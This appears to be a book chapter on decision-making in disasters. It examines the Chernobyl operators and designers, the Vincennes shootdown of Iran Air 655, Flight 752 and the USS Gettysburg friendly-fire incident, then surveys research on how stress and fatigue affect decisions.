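Engineers discovered the positive scram effect in late 1983, both in a new RBMK starting up at Ignalina in Lithuania and in Chernobyl's reactor 4. The Kurchatov Institute warned that it was extremely dangerous. The chief designer told the other RBMK stations that he would limit how many rods crews could fully withdraw, and engineers proposed rods without the water column underneath. According to INSAG-7, nobody imposed the limit or corrected the rods, apparently because many people thought the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

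An earlier warning had come from the Leningrad station, where an RBMK released radioactivity in an accident in November 1975. A Soviet commission recommended a faster shutdown system the following year. But officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel tube, and operators of other RBMKs did not learn that the design was involved. The operators at Three Mile Island had also never heard of a danger that engineers had described years in advance.

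The repairs after 1986 also fit badly with the original account. Within about six weeks of the explosion, the authorities had announced a first set of changes. Over the next few years they put some 80 fixed absorbers into each core, doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods and replaced the faulty rods. They cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and added 24 fast rods that could act in less than 2.5 seconds. They also prohibited steady operation below 700 MW, the rule the operators had supposedly broken. Steinberg's commission argued that such measures were inconsistent with blaming the staff alone. Engineers sometimes protect a sound plant against careless crews, so the repairs are not conclusive, but if poor discipline had been the only problem, the reactors would not have needed new control rods.

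### What remains against the operators

INSAG still held that the operators' critical actions were "most ill judged". Its harshest criticism was that when the reactor did not return to the planned power, the staff changed the test conditions on the spot instead of stopping to have the changes reviewed, even though the reactor was in a very different state from the one the test programme assumed. This criticism does not depend on any disputed rule about low power. In Reason's terms the change looks like a violation, although Dyatlov had drawn up the programme himself and may have thought he was free to change the planned power.

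The breach of the 15-rod minimum is harder to classify. The later calculation put the margin at eight rods just before the test, and INSAG thinks it had already fallen below the minimum by 01:00. But the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin from about 4,000 readings, and was about 50 metres from the control console. The reactor had no alarm or automatic shutdown for a low margin, although Soviet regulations required warnings for important limits. INSAG thinks the operator probably did not know the figure, but probably knew that it was falling as the xenon built up. If so, he did not knowingly cross the limit, but he continued without checking the margin.

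It is less clear whether there was a separate breach on the morning of 25 April. The commission assumed that the staff deliberately kept the reactor running for more than six hours after the computer's figure for the margin fell below 15. Dyatlov replied that the program had left out 12 partly inserted automatic rods, and that the true margin was at least 15. An entry in the operating log supports his claim that the program was at fault. The commission agreed that this breach, if it was one, did not cause the accident.

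INSAG's other criticism would apply even to a reactor with sound rods. A rod that is fully out of the core does very little when it first moves, so a crew who raise nearly all their rods give up the ability to stop the reactor quickly. INSAG thought avoiding this should be second nature to any responsible crew. The Chernobyl crew could have seen, without waiting for the computer, that most of the rods were up. But they had been taught to associate the margin with steering the reactor, and none of their documents explained that it also determined whether they could stop it.

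At low power, the operators could not use the detectors inside the core, and those outside could not show how power was distributed between the top and the bottom. INSAG estimates that an operator in this position might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, relying mainly on experience and intuition. Few of the operators had experience of a reactor that was both at low power and unevenly poisoned with xenon.

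### Dyatlov's defence

Dyatlov suffered burns over 35 per cent of his body and a radiation dose of about 600 rem (6 sieverts), which is often fatal. Toptunov and Akimov died within weeks. A Soviet court sentenced Dyatlov to ten years in 1987, and the authorities released him in October 1990 because of his health. In 1991 he argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's design was the "sole reason" for the accident. Four years later he replied to INSAG-7 almost paragraph by paragraph in a second article for the magazine.

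He objected first to INSAG's suggestion that the slowing pumps had helped to start the surge. He said that the flow of water dropped by only about 10 per cent in 36 seconds, which the automatic regulator easily handled, and that the pumps worked normally until the power shot up. The evidence supports him. Steinberg's commission found no increase in power during the test before Toptunov pressed the button, and in May 1986 the pumps' designers had ruled out a breakdown. If this is right, the test was harmless, and the reactor would also have exploded if the crew had cancelled the test at the last moment and pressed AZ-5.

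Dyatlov also denied that the crew had pressed the button in response to an emergency. The plan was to shut the reactor down as part of the test, and he remembered that the control room was quiet when Akimov signalled to Toptunov to press it. He had wondered why the order had not come at the start. The plant's records contain no emergency signal in the seconds before the button was pressed, but the commission wrote in 1991 that it could not establish why Toptunov and Akimov acted. Steinberg later went further and said they had pressed the button because the test was complete. That is the most natural reading, although it rests partly on the account of Dyatlov, who had a conviction to contest.

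His argument about the margin is weaker. He accepted that the crew had overlooked a fall from 15 rods to eight, and said that they had "7 rods on their conscience". He then used a published estimate that 25 rods changed the void effect by 0.5 per cent. Seven rods would therefore have added 7/25 × 0.5, or 0.14 per cent, to a void effect that was already between 2.5 and 3 per cent. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the other way in which a low margin was dangerous, which was its effect on the scram. By the commission's figures, a shutdown with a margin of about 15 rods would have begun weakly, while one with a margin of seven would have raised reactivity for the first eight seconds, so those seven rods may well have decided the outcome.

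Dyatlov replied that with properly designed rods, no arrangement of them could have turned a shutdown into a power surge, and that nobody had told the operators theirs could. He also doubted that 15 rods would have been safe. This is a strong defence of the crew's conduct, because they could not weigh a danger that the designers had kept from them, but it does not show that the breach made no physical difference.

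Dyatlov said he had chosen 700 MW for the test only because he expected to test the main safety valves at the same time, and each valve needed 725 tonnes of steam an hour. Once the valve test was dropped, he said, 200 MW was enough and the regulations allowed it. INSAG believed that the crew had settled for 200 MW because they could not raise the power any further. Dyatlov replied that a reactor with a positive power coefficient, one in which a rise in power adds reactivity, gains power easily. But by his own account the staff had measured a negative coefficient near full power and used it in their daily work, so this cannot have been his reasoning that night. Either way, he confirms INSAG's main complaint, that he changed the programme himself without an independent review.

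"Sole reason" is therefore too strong. In its own summary, the commission said that the staff's errors initiated the accident and that the reactor's defects made the consequences disproportionately disastrous. The same errors would probably have ended in an ordinary shutdown if the rods had been sound, and the faulty rods would probably have stopped the reactor if the margin had been 30 rods. Some of the designers had known about the defect for more than two years, but the operators were relying on a shutdown system that they had every reason to trust.

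### The point of no return

At Chernobyl the emergency shutdown, which everyone regarded as safe, set off the explosion, whereas at Tenerife and over Sakhalin the captain or the commanders could have taken a safe action until the last moment and did not. Steinberg's commission concluded, subject to further study, that from about 00:30 the crew could no longer have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core. On that view, the point of no return came nearly an hour before the explosion, as Toptunov began raising rods to recover from the fall in power.

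Dyatlov puts the margin at midnight at 24 rods, so a shutdown at 00:28 would probably have worked. It would also have sacrificed little, because the reactor was closing for maintenance anyway and the test could have waited for the next maintenance shutdown. By the threshold formula, even a very small chance of disaster would have justified abandoning the test. But the crew had no reason to think that a reactor could explode in this way, so they saw only a choice between delaying the test and a tiresome hour if they continued.

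The definition of the point of no return, however, covers any action that would still have worked, even one the crew did not know they needed. Someone who understood the defect might have lowered the rods a few at a time, or used the shortened rods that entered the core from below. In 1977 the designers had proposed making the shortened rods enter automatically in an emergency, but most RBMKs, including reactor 4, never received the change. It is uncertain whether either method would have saved such an unstable reactor. If one could have, the last chance came only seconds before Toptunov pressed the button, but he would have needed information that the designers had not given him.

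Leaving the decision to the reactor's automatic protection would not have helped, because it used the same rods at the same speed. The signal that supposedly would have saved the reactor would have inserted them when the steam valves closed, 36 seconds before Toptunov did.

The reactor could also have reached that state without a reckless crew. The commission described an RBMK running normally, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, when an automatic system cuts its power. About an hour later, xenon could have reduced the margin to below 15 rods at a power of 200 to 300 MW, and any further shutdown, automatic or manual, could have ended as it did on 26 April. Dyatlov believed that RBMKs had come close to such an accident several times. Operators had occasionally seen alarms for high and fast-rising power just after an emergency shutdown, and had dismissed them as false because they could not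 explain them. The detectors behind those alarms had no automatic recorder, so nobody can now tell how large the surges were.

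## Iran Air 655, 1988: a climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner, an Airbus A300, had left Bandar Abbas on Iran's southern coast seven minutes earlier on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The ship's crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had told their captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

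Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American military's inquiry and signed his report on 28 July. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of his superiors, who disagreed with one another about how much the crew's errors had mattered. Fogarty could check the crew's memories against magnetic tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, a network of radar and computers that tracks many aircraft at once. The tapes recorded the airliner's position, height and speed throughout the flight, and which aircraft most of the operators had selected on their consoles, but not what Rogers and his two senior officers did at theirs.

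### The Stark and the summer of 1988

Iran and Iraq had been attacking merchant shipping in the Gulf since 1984, and in 1987 the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers. On 17 May of that year, the pilot of an Iraqi jet mistakenly fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The Stark's crew had tracked the jet but did not fire at it, and 37 of them died. After the attack, the Navy gave its captains revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first, which made false alarms more likely.

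Rogers also had recent reasons to expect an air attack. On 18 April 1988, during a battle between American and Iranian ships, Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which is both a civil airport and a military base. Iran had since moved F-14s there, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack around the American holiday on 4 July.

Other figures in Fogarty's report suggested that an air attack was unlikely. Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986, the last confirmed attack was in February 1988, and there was no record of an F-14 bombing a ship. In the month before 3 July, American warships issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft, but Fogarty lists no attack by any of these. Only two challenges went to airliners, although well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the region every week. An officer who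 remembered those challenges might expect an unidentified aircraft to be military, but he had little reason to expect it to attack.

### The gun battle

At about 07:40 Iranian time, the Navy's surface commander in the Gulf sent the Vincennes north to support the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, whose crew had seen 13 Iranian gunboats near merchant ships. At 09:45 the crew of the Vincennes' helicopter reported that one group of boats had fired at them. The helicopter crew had seen flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. Rogers headed for the boats at high speed.

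At 10:09 Rogers asked for permission to open fire. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American force from a ship in Bahrain, told him to check that the boats were not leaving. Rogers replied that they were coming closer, and the surface commander gave permission. Both ships opened fire at 10:13, four minutes before Flight 655 took off.

At 10:20 one of the Vincennes' two guns jammed with a round in the barrel. An officer ordered a full turn at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointing at the nearest boats. The ship heeled so sharply that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where Rogers was directing the fight.

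Four large screens in that room showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude. Crew members had to read that from a small display on their own consoles. Rogers seldom used his and relied on what people told him. He had moved his best air-defence officer, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, to the seat beside him, and had left a less experienced man to coordinate the ship's own air defence. Lustig also had to report to Less by radio on both the boats and the aircraft, and Fogarty thought this made it harder for Lustig to assess the aircraft himself.

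### Seven minutes in the air

The ship's radar picked up Flight 655 at 10:17, 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", which was standard for an unidentified aircraft leaving the Iranian coast. Another operator checked it against the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late and he found no match.

At 10:20 that second operator announced he had seen a military code used by Iranian F-14s. Within about a minute, the aircraft was labeled an F-14 on the large screen. By then Lustig had also told Less that the Vincennes would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away unless it turned away. Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

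Fogarty estimated that Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and that he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. Lustig asked to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but Rogers held back because nobody had detected the radar signals that a fighter normally emits. Instead, he had the ship's targeting radar pointed at the aircraft. This would have triggered a warning in a fighter's cockpit, and the pilot might have turned away, but airliners do not carry the receiver needed to detect the radar. Lustig thought that the aircraft then veered towards the Montgomery.

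After Flight 655 came within 15 nautical miles, the tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports around the room, began to report that it was losing height. Rogers gave the order to fire at 10:24:05. The missiles hit the airliner eight nautical miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing.

Waiting was more dangerous for Rogers than it had been for the captain at Tenerife. An attacker carrying Maverick missiles could have fired from 13 nautical miles, so an armed F-14 would already have been in range. The aircraft was covering more than six nautical miles a minute, and after one more minute it would have been within four nautical miles.

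### Why nobody answered the warnings

Rogers treated the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. According to UPI (1988), ICAO found that American ships sent seven warnings on a military distress frequency that the airliner had no radio to receive, and four more on the civil distress frequency, which Iran Air had told its crews to monitor. ICAO concluded that the pilots either were not listening to that frequency so early in the flight or did not realise that the warnings were meant for them.

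Both explanations are plausible. Fogarty noted that the pilots were busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres, and that the Navy's standard wording did not make clear which aircraft a ship was calling. The warnings gave a course, speed and altitude, and several on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". In Fogarty's timeline, the frigate USS Sides sent the only warning that quoted the airliner's transponder code, about a minute before Rogers fired.

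Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways crew had turned as the USS Halyburton instructed and nearly collided with another airliner. Silence was therefore weak evidence of hostile intent. An attacker would have ignored the calls, but so would an airliner's crew who had not heard them or had not realised the calls were meant for them.

### Where the military code came from

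In the military's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ship or aircraft sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft being identified replies with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, while only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 transmitted its assigned Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit it, and the Vincennes' computers recorded no other code for it.

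The operator who announced the F-14 was using a separate device to question aircraft and read their replies. When he selected an aircraft on his console, the device set a "gate" around the aircraft's position at that moment and accepted replies only from inside it. The gate did not move with the aircraft. He selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. In that time it flew about seven nautical miles, while the gate stayed near the airfield.

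Fogarty concluded that the Mode II code, 1100, probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The Vincennes would not normally have picked up a signal from the ground that far away, but a layer of air over the sea that morning was carrying radio waves beyond their usual range. The crew saw the code only briefly, and nobody could identify the aircraft that sent it. The tactical information coordinator interrogated Flight 655's transponder again and got only a Mode III reply, but the F-14 label stayed on the screen.

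In Reason's terms, failing to move the gate was probably a lapse, and a gate that did not follow the selected aircraft was a latent condition. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make it follow.

### What the tapes held and what the crew remembered

The crew's memories of the last minute differed sharply from the tapes.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Recalled by members of the crew |
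|---|---|---|
| Altitude | about 12,000 feet, rising to 12,950 at launch | about 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | climbing throughout | descending |
| Speed | about 380 knots | about 445 knots |
| IFF codes | Mode III 6760 only | Mode II 1100 and Mode III 6675 |

Some of the crew remembered altitudes close to the true ones, and the reports Rogers heard were accurate until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Even the false speed was poor evidence of a fighter, because an Airbus cruises at 450 to 460 knots.

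The figure of 7,800 feet matches the height Flight 655 passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. At least one operator seems to have remembered that reading as an earlier one. He told the investigators, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." His memory is therefore weak evidence of what he believed before the launch.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because they came before Rogers fired. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, placed the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The tactical information coordinator testified that he took "every open shot" on the internal radio circuit to remind his seniors of the aircraft, and others remembered him shouting. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners might have taken it for altitude, or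 the coordinator might have confused the two numbers on his display.

Fogarty also consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, and their explanation became the best-known finding of the inquiry. They suggested scenario fulfilment, in which a person unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already expect. The coordinator was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run and would have expected it to descend, so he may have perceived a descent. The roboticist Ronald Arkin later cited this as a failing that a machine would not have.

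The evidence for scenario fulfilment is indirect. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and nobody could test their explanation of the crew's behaviour. Fogarty wrote only that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". The errors about the code, height, speed and descent all made the aircraft look more like an attacking fighter, which fits the theory, because random misreadings should have made it look less like one in some cases. But the crew were also hearing one another's reports, so one man's error could have caused several of the others.

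Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives stress a smaller role and defends Rogers's argument that the crew confused two aircraft. The Vincennes first assigned Flight 655 track number 4474, which soon changed to 4131. The number 4474 then belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. According to Fogarty's timeline, an operator selected that aircraft for five seconds at about 10:22, when it was flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, almost exactly the speed that some of the crew remembered for Flight 655. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing a number at the same time on the data link between the ships, but a person could still have looked up the old number. However, the match in speed may be a coincidence, and the operator who selected the other aircraft was not the one who later recalled 445 knots.

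On any of these accounts, Lustig could have corrected the report by glancing at the display in front of him. General George Crist, Fogarty's immediate superior, pointed out that it would have shown Lustig at once that the aircraft was climbing. Lustig passed on the report without looking. He said of the men who gave it, "I had no reason to doubt them."

### The view from USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 nautical miles away, and its captain, David Carlson, was tracking the same aircraft. He heard the Vincennes call it an F-14 but judged that it was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it was giving off no fighter radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had done no harm. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

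Two of Carlson's crew went further and identified the aircraft as a regular civil flight. They said they had told a senior officer in the control room, who did not remember hearing it. Others recalled people in the room shouting that it was an airliner. The released timeline contains no message relaying any of this to the Vincennes.

Carlson had an easier decision than Rogers because the aircraft was not flying towards him and his ship was not in a gun battle. But he accepted that the aircraft was an F-14, reasoned partly from what an F-14 could do, and still correctly concluded that it was not a threat. The false code therefore did not by itself make an attack the only reasonable interpretation.

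### How much one report could change

Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that something is true by the strength of each new piece of evidence, can illustrate the effect of the false reports. The values here are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that one in ten aircraft approaching an American ship during such a battle means to attack, which gives odds of 1 to 9. If an attacker is ten times as likely as any other aircraft to be linked with a military code, the code raises the odds to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53 per cent.

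Now suppose that a harmless aircraft is ten times as likely as an attacker to be climbing at that point. A true report of a climb would divide the odds by ten and return them to 1 to 9, a 10 per cent chance that the aircraft is an attacker. If an attacker is five times as likely as a harmless aircraft to be descending, the false report of a descent instead multiplies the odds by five, to 50 to 9, or 85 per cent.

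Whether a probability of 85 per cent justifies firing depends on how many people each mistake would kill. With 290 people on an airliner and an attack that would kill 37 sailors, as on the Stark, the threshold is 290 / (290 + 37), or 89 per cent, so Rogers should have held his fire even after the false report. If an attack would instead have killed 300 of his crew, the threshold falls to 49 per cent, and he should have fired after the false report but not after a true one.

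The calculation also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent, and the report of a descent probably was not. If the coordinator reported a descent because he already believed the aircraft was an F-14, he might have reported it whatever the aircraft was doing. In that case his report carried no information, and the probability should have stayed at 53 per cent. Rogers had no way of knowing that he was in effect counting the military code twice.

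The probability that the aircraft was hostile also depends on the starting odds. With the first section's base rate of one hostile aircraft in a hundred, the code and the false descent together would raise it to only 34 per cent, below both thresholds.

### Whether the errors were critical

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no disciplinary action. He also wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. General Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and sent Lustig a letter of censure for not checking it.

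Admiral Crowe disagreed with both men. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker, he said, could have transmitted a civil code or flown in an airway to hide among airliners. He doubted that the altitude would have settled the matter, because even at 13,000 feet the aircraft could still have attacked within the next nine miles. Crowe had the letter to Lustig withdrawn. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told reporters that the errors, even taken together, did not appear to change the picture decisively, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

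Crowe was right that Rogers was running out of distance and would soon have had to decide with or without the report. But most of the other signs on his list also fitted an ordinary airliner. Every flight from Bandar Abbas took off from a joint military and civilian airfield, and any flight to Dubai would head towards the ship, which had moved to within a mile of the airway's centre. If those signs and an unanswered radio call were enough to justify firing, airliners on that route were in danger whenever a warship was fighting below them.

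Rogers' conduct also weakens Crowe's case. When the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, Rogers already believed it was an F-14, and it was approaching and ignoring warnings, but he did not fire. By the time he did, it was closer and his crew had told him it was diving. Rogers testified that altitude was only one of many pieces of information, and nobody can separate the effect of the reported altitude from that of the shrinking distance. Fogarty, however, called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

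On the first day, Crowe himself had wrongly told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his early statements with Fogarty's findings.

As at Three Mile Island, equipment had the right reading and people acted on a wrong one. An automatic system would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Aegis measured the altitude correctly but could not identify aircraft types, and its radar could not tell an Airbus from a fighter by size. A program that fired whenever an "assumed enemy" came close and ignored warnings would also have shot down Flight 655.

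### The case against the captain

Some critics think Rogers made his worst decisions before the airliner took off. Carlson wrote in the naval magazine Proceedings in 1989 that the Vincennes had behaved aggressively for weeks before the shootdown. These critics believe Rogers sought a fight with the gunboats and so helped create the confusion and haste in which his crew misread the aircraft.

The ship's position supports part of the criticism. The crew of the Vincennes claimed in their warnings to be in international waters. The Islamic Republic of Iran's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1989), which opened a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, places the ship in Iranian territorial waters. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), published by an American association that records diplomats' memories, also places it there and describes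 it as pursuing the gunboats. In 1992, after Newsweek published the same charge, Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had crossed into Iranian waters but denied a cover-up.

Rogers had some defence. His superiors had sent him north, and he had asked for permission before firing. He said he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards his ships, and Fogarty accepted that the boats had fired first. But if Rogers could have withdrawn at 10:09, when Less asked whether the boats were leaving, that was the last time a decision about the boats would have saved the airliner. He could not have known this, because the airliner was still on the ground. The error became irreversible only when the missiles were launched, and until then a look at one display could have changed the decision to fire.

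Fogarty also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle that had been going on for some time. The control tower at Bandar Abbas did not warn the crew about the fighting. *Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) records that the pilots were properly qualified and showed no sign of being unfit.

Iran wanted ICAO's governing council to condemn the United States. In March 1989, the council instead passed a resolution that deplored the accidental destruction of the airliner as a result of "events and errors in identification" and urged governments to coordinate civil and military flying better. *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992) reproduces the resolution. The United States later settled the court case by paying $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault's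 *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*.

General Crist also asked the Navy to study how stress affected the crews of complex warships, and the Navy later funded a long research programme on decisions under stress.

### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected retaliation. The government had not closed the airspace, and the flight had left almost an hour late.

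According to Iran's civil aviation investigators, the unit had moved its launcher without realigning the radar. Directions on the operator's screen were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran seemed to be flying towards it. The operator tried to report the target, could not reach his commanders, and fired without permission. The investigators relied heavily on the military's own account, so this sequence of events is less certain than the one on the Vincennes.

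The operator near Tehran, like Rogers' crew on the Vincennes, was expecting an attack and mistook a departing airliner for the attacker. But the Vincennes crew misreported correct data, while the operator seems to have correctly read a misleading screen. Checking the screen again would have helped the Vincennes crew, but it would not have helped him. He needed someone with a different source of information, and he could not reach anyone.

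### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, another American Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea. The fighters were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which the Gettysburg was helping to protect. The two men in the first fighter saw a missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. Both survived.

The Navy published its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the crew of the Gettysburg mistook the fighters for anti-ship missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times in little over a year, so a real missile was much more likely than an attacking F-14 had been in 1988. The Gettysburg had entered the area only a few days earlier. Some of the crew believed that all the carrier's aircraft had landed, and two still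 in the air were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

The data link between the ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, and the IFF equipment had been faulty for weeks. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. If an enemy never answers an IFF signal and only one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to answer, silence multiplies the odds of an enemy by 100. If faulty equipment keeps half of the friendly aircraft from answering, silence only doubles those odds. A crew who do not know about the fault will therefore be far too confident that a silent aircraft is an enemy.

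U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning the captain's subordinates did not challenge him firmly enough. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. The investigators found that the captain, Justin Hodges, had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him recover it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

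The Gettysburg's crew launched the two missiles within about a minute. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the carrier group's watch officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. The second missile ran out of fuel and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

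## What stress, fatigue and time pressure do to decisions

Explanations of the five disasters often mention stress, fatigue and haste together. Investigators cannot separate their effects afterwards because they cannot repeat an accident with a rested crew, but experimenters can impose them one at a time. In experiments, people under stress tend to stop considering their options too soon, people short of sleep make poor use of feedback, and people in a hurry act on less evidence. The remedies therefore differ, since extra time helps a hurried person but may do little for a frightened or exhausted one.

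### Acute stress

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook reviewed earlier experiments and proposed that emotional arousal narrows the range of cues people use. He argued that people drop irrelevant cues first, so mild arousal can improve performance. As arousal rises they start to drop relevant cues too, and they do so sooner on complex tasks, which have more relevant cues. Gershon Weltman and colleagues tested the idea in 1971 on volunteers in a pressure chamber, who believed they were on a simulated dive to 60 feet although the pressure never changed. The volunteers did as well as a comparison group on the main task but noticed fewer lights at the edge of their vision.

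In 1987, the psychologist Giora Keinan examined whether stressed people choose before they have seen all their options. He gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer that recorded which alternatives they looked at and in what order. Two groups worked under the threat of electric shocks, and only one of them had some control over the shocks. A third group faced no threat. Both threatened groups were more likely to answer before they had seen every alternative, and they looked through the alternatives less systematically. Students who searched this way tended to get more answers wrong. Having some control over the shocks made no difference.

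The students in Keinan's study cut their search of the options short even though they had no time limit. If control room crews do the same, having plenty of time in an emergency will not by itself lead to a careful decision, and somebody has to make the crew look at the options they have skipped.

Larger reviews suggest that the average effect of laboratory stress is small. In 2016 Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 sets of data from 1,829 people who had made decisions with uncertain outcomes, many of them in gambling games. Stressed people took more risks and chose worse, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. In a random pair of one stressed and one unstressed person, the stressed person would have made the riskier or worse choices about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if stress had no effect. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations in games where taking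 risks lost money, and close to zero in the others.

*Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarises two explanations that Starcke and Brand considered. Stress may make immediate rewards more attractive, or it may lead people to choose unsystematically without considering every option. The second explanation fits Keinan's result.

The data sets averaged only 57 people each. A study of that size, with half the participants under stress, would detect an effect of 0.17 about one time in ten. This may be why findings on differences between men and women are so inconsistent. According to *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*, some experimenters found that stress made men take more risks and women fewer, others that it made men more cautious, and others found no difference between the sexes.

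*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields and colleagues, 2016) pooled experiments on the mental abilities that decisions depend on. Stress reduced working memory (holding and using information in mind) by about 0.2 standard deviations and cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or rules) by about 0.3. People under stress were also worse at ignoring distractions but better at holding back an automatic response, which does not fit the common belief that frightened people act on impulse.

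Dang (2017) disputed this last result in a commentary with the same title, arguing that the team had misclassified many of the tests. For example, one test asked people to repeat a list in order, which he considered a test of memory rather than of ignoring distractions. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the team had followed earlier research and that the literature gave little support to Dang's alternative. The dispute does not affect the findings of losses in memory and flexibility, but it leaves open whether stress makes an officer more or less likely to fire on impulse.

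### What laboratory stress leaves out

In a typical experiment, volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of unsmiling judges, or hold a hand in ice water. They don't expect to die, and the decisions they make usually come later and have nothing to do with the stressor. A ship's captain in an emergency is afraid of the consequences of the decision he is making. These differences suggest that the pooled figures understate the effect of a real emergency. But most of the volunteers are students with no training in the task, and practice may protect a professional crew. The figures therefore cannot show how much stress harmed any of the crews in the five disasters.

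In 1962 Mitchell Berkun and colleagues described an experiment in which the crew of a military aircraft pretended that it was about to crash. The American soldiers on board had to fill in complicated forms during the supposed emergency, and they made more mistakes than a comparison group on the ground. No ethics committee would allow this today, so researchers now have to study people who face danger anyway.

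In one such study, *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets*, military cadets instead did better on a test of attention and sequencing after parachute jumps than before them. They may have improved because they had already taken the test once and were safely on the ground by the second attempt. The test also measured simpler skills than most of those in the review by Shields and colleagues. The study gives some reason to doubt that every kind of thinking gets worse under stress, but it provides little evidence about choices made during the jump.

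### Fatigue

The best-known experiments on fatigue compare it with drunkenness. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid tested 40 people on a hand-eye tracking task, once while keeping them awake for 28 hours and once while giving them alcohol every half-hour. After 17 hours awake they performed about as badly as with 0.05 per cent alcohol in their blood, and after 24 hours about as badly as with 0.10 per cent, which is above the legal limit of 0.08 per cent for drivers in England and most of the United States. Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer repeated the comparison in 2000 with a wider range of tests on 39 people, mostly transport workers. After 17 to 19 hours awake, their subjects did at least as badly on some tests as they did at 0.05 per cent, and on some they responded up to 50 per cent more slowly.

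Tests on real roads gave similar results. In *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving*, people drove after a night without sleep while instruments measured how much the car weaved. The weaving increased by 4.2 centimetres, about as much as at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent, and many drives had to end early because the drivers were too tired. In a simulator study, *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, lack of sleep slowed braking and lane changes by 0.63 seconds, while alcohol slowed them by only 0.12 seconds. The tired drivers felt less impaired after drinking coffee, but their driving kept getting worse. A tired operator's assurance that he is fit to continue is therefore poor evidence.

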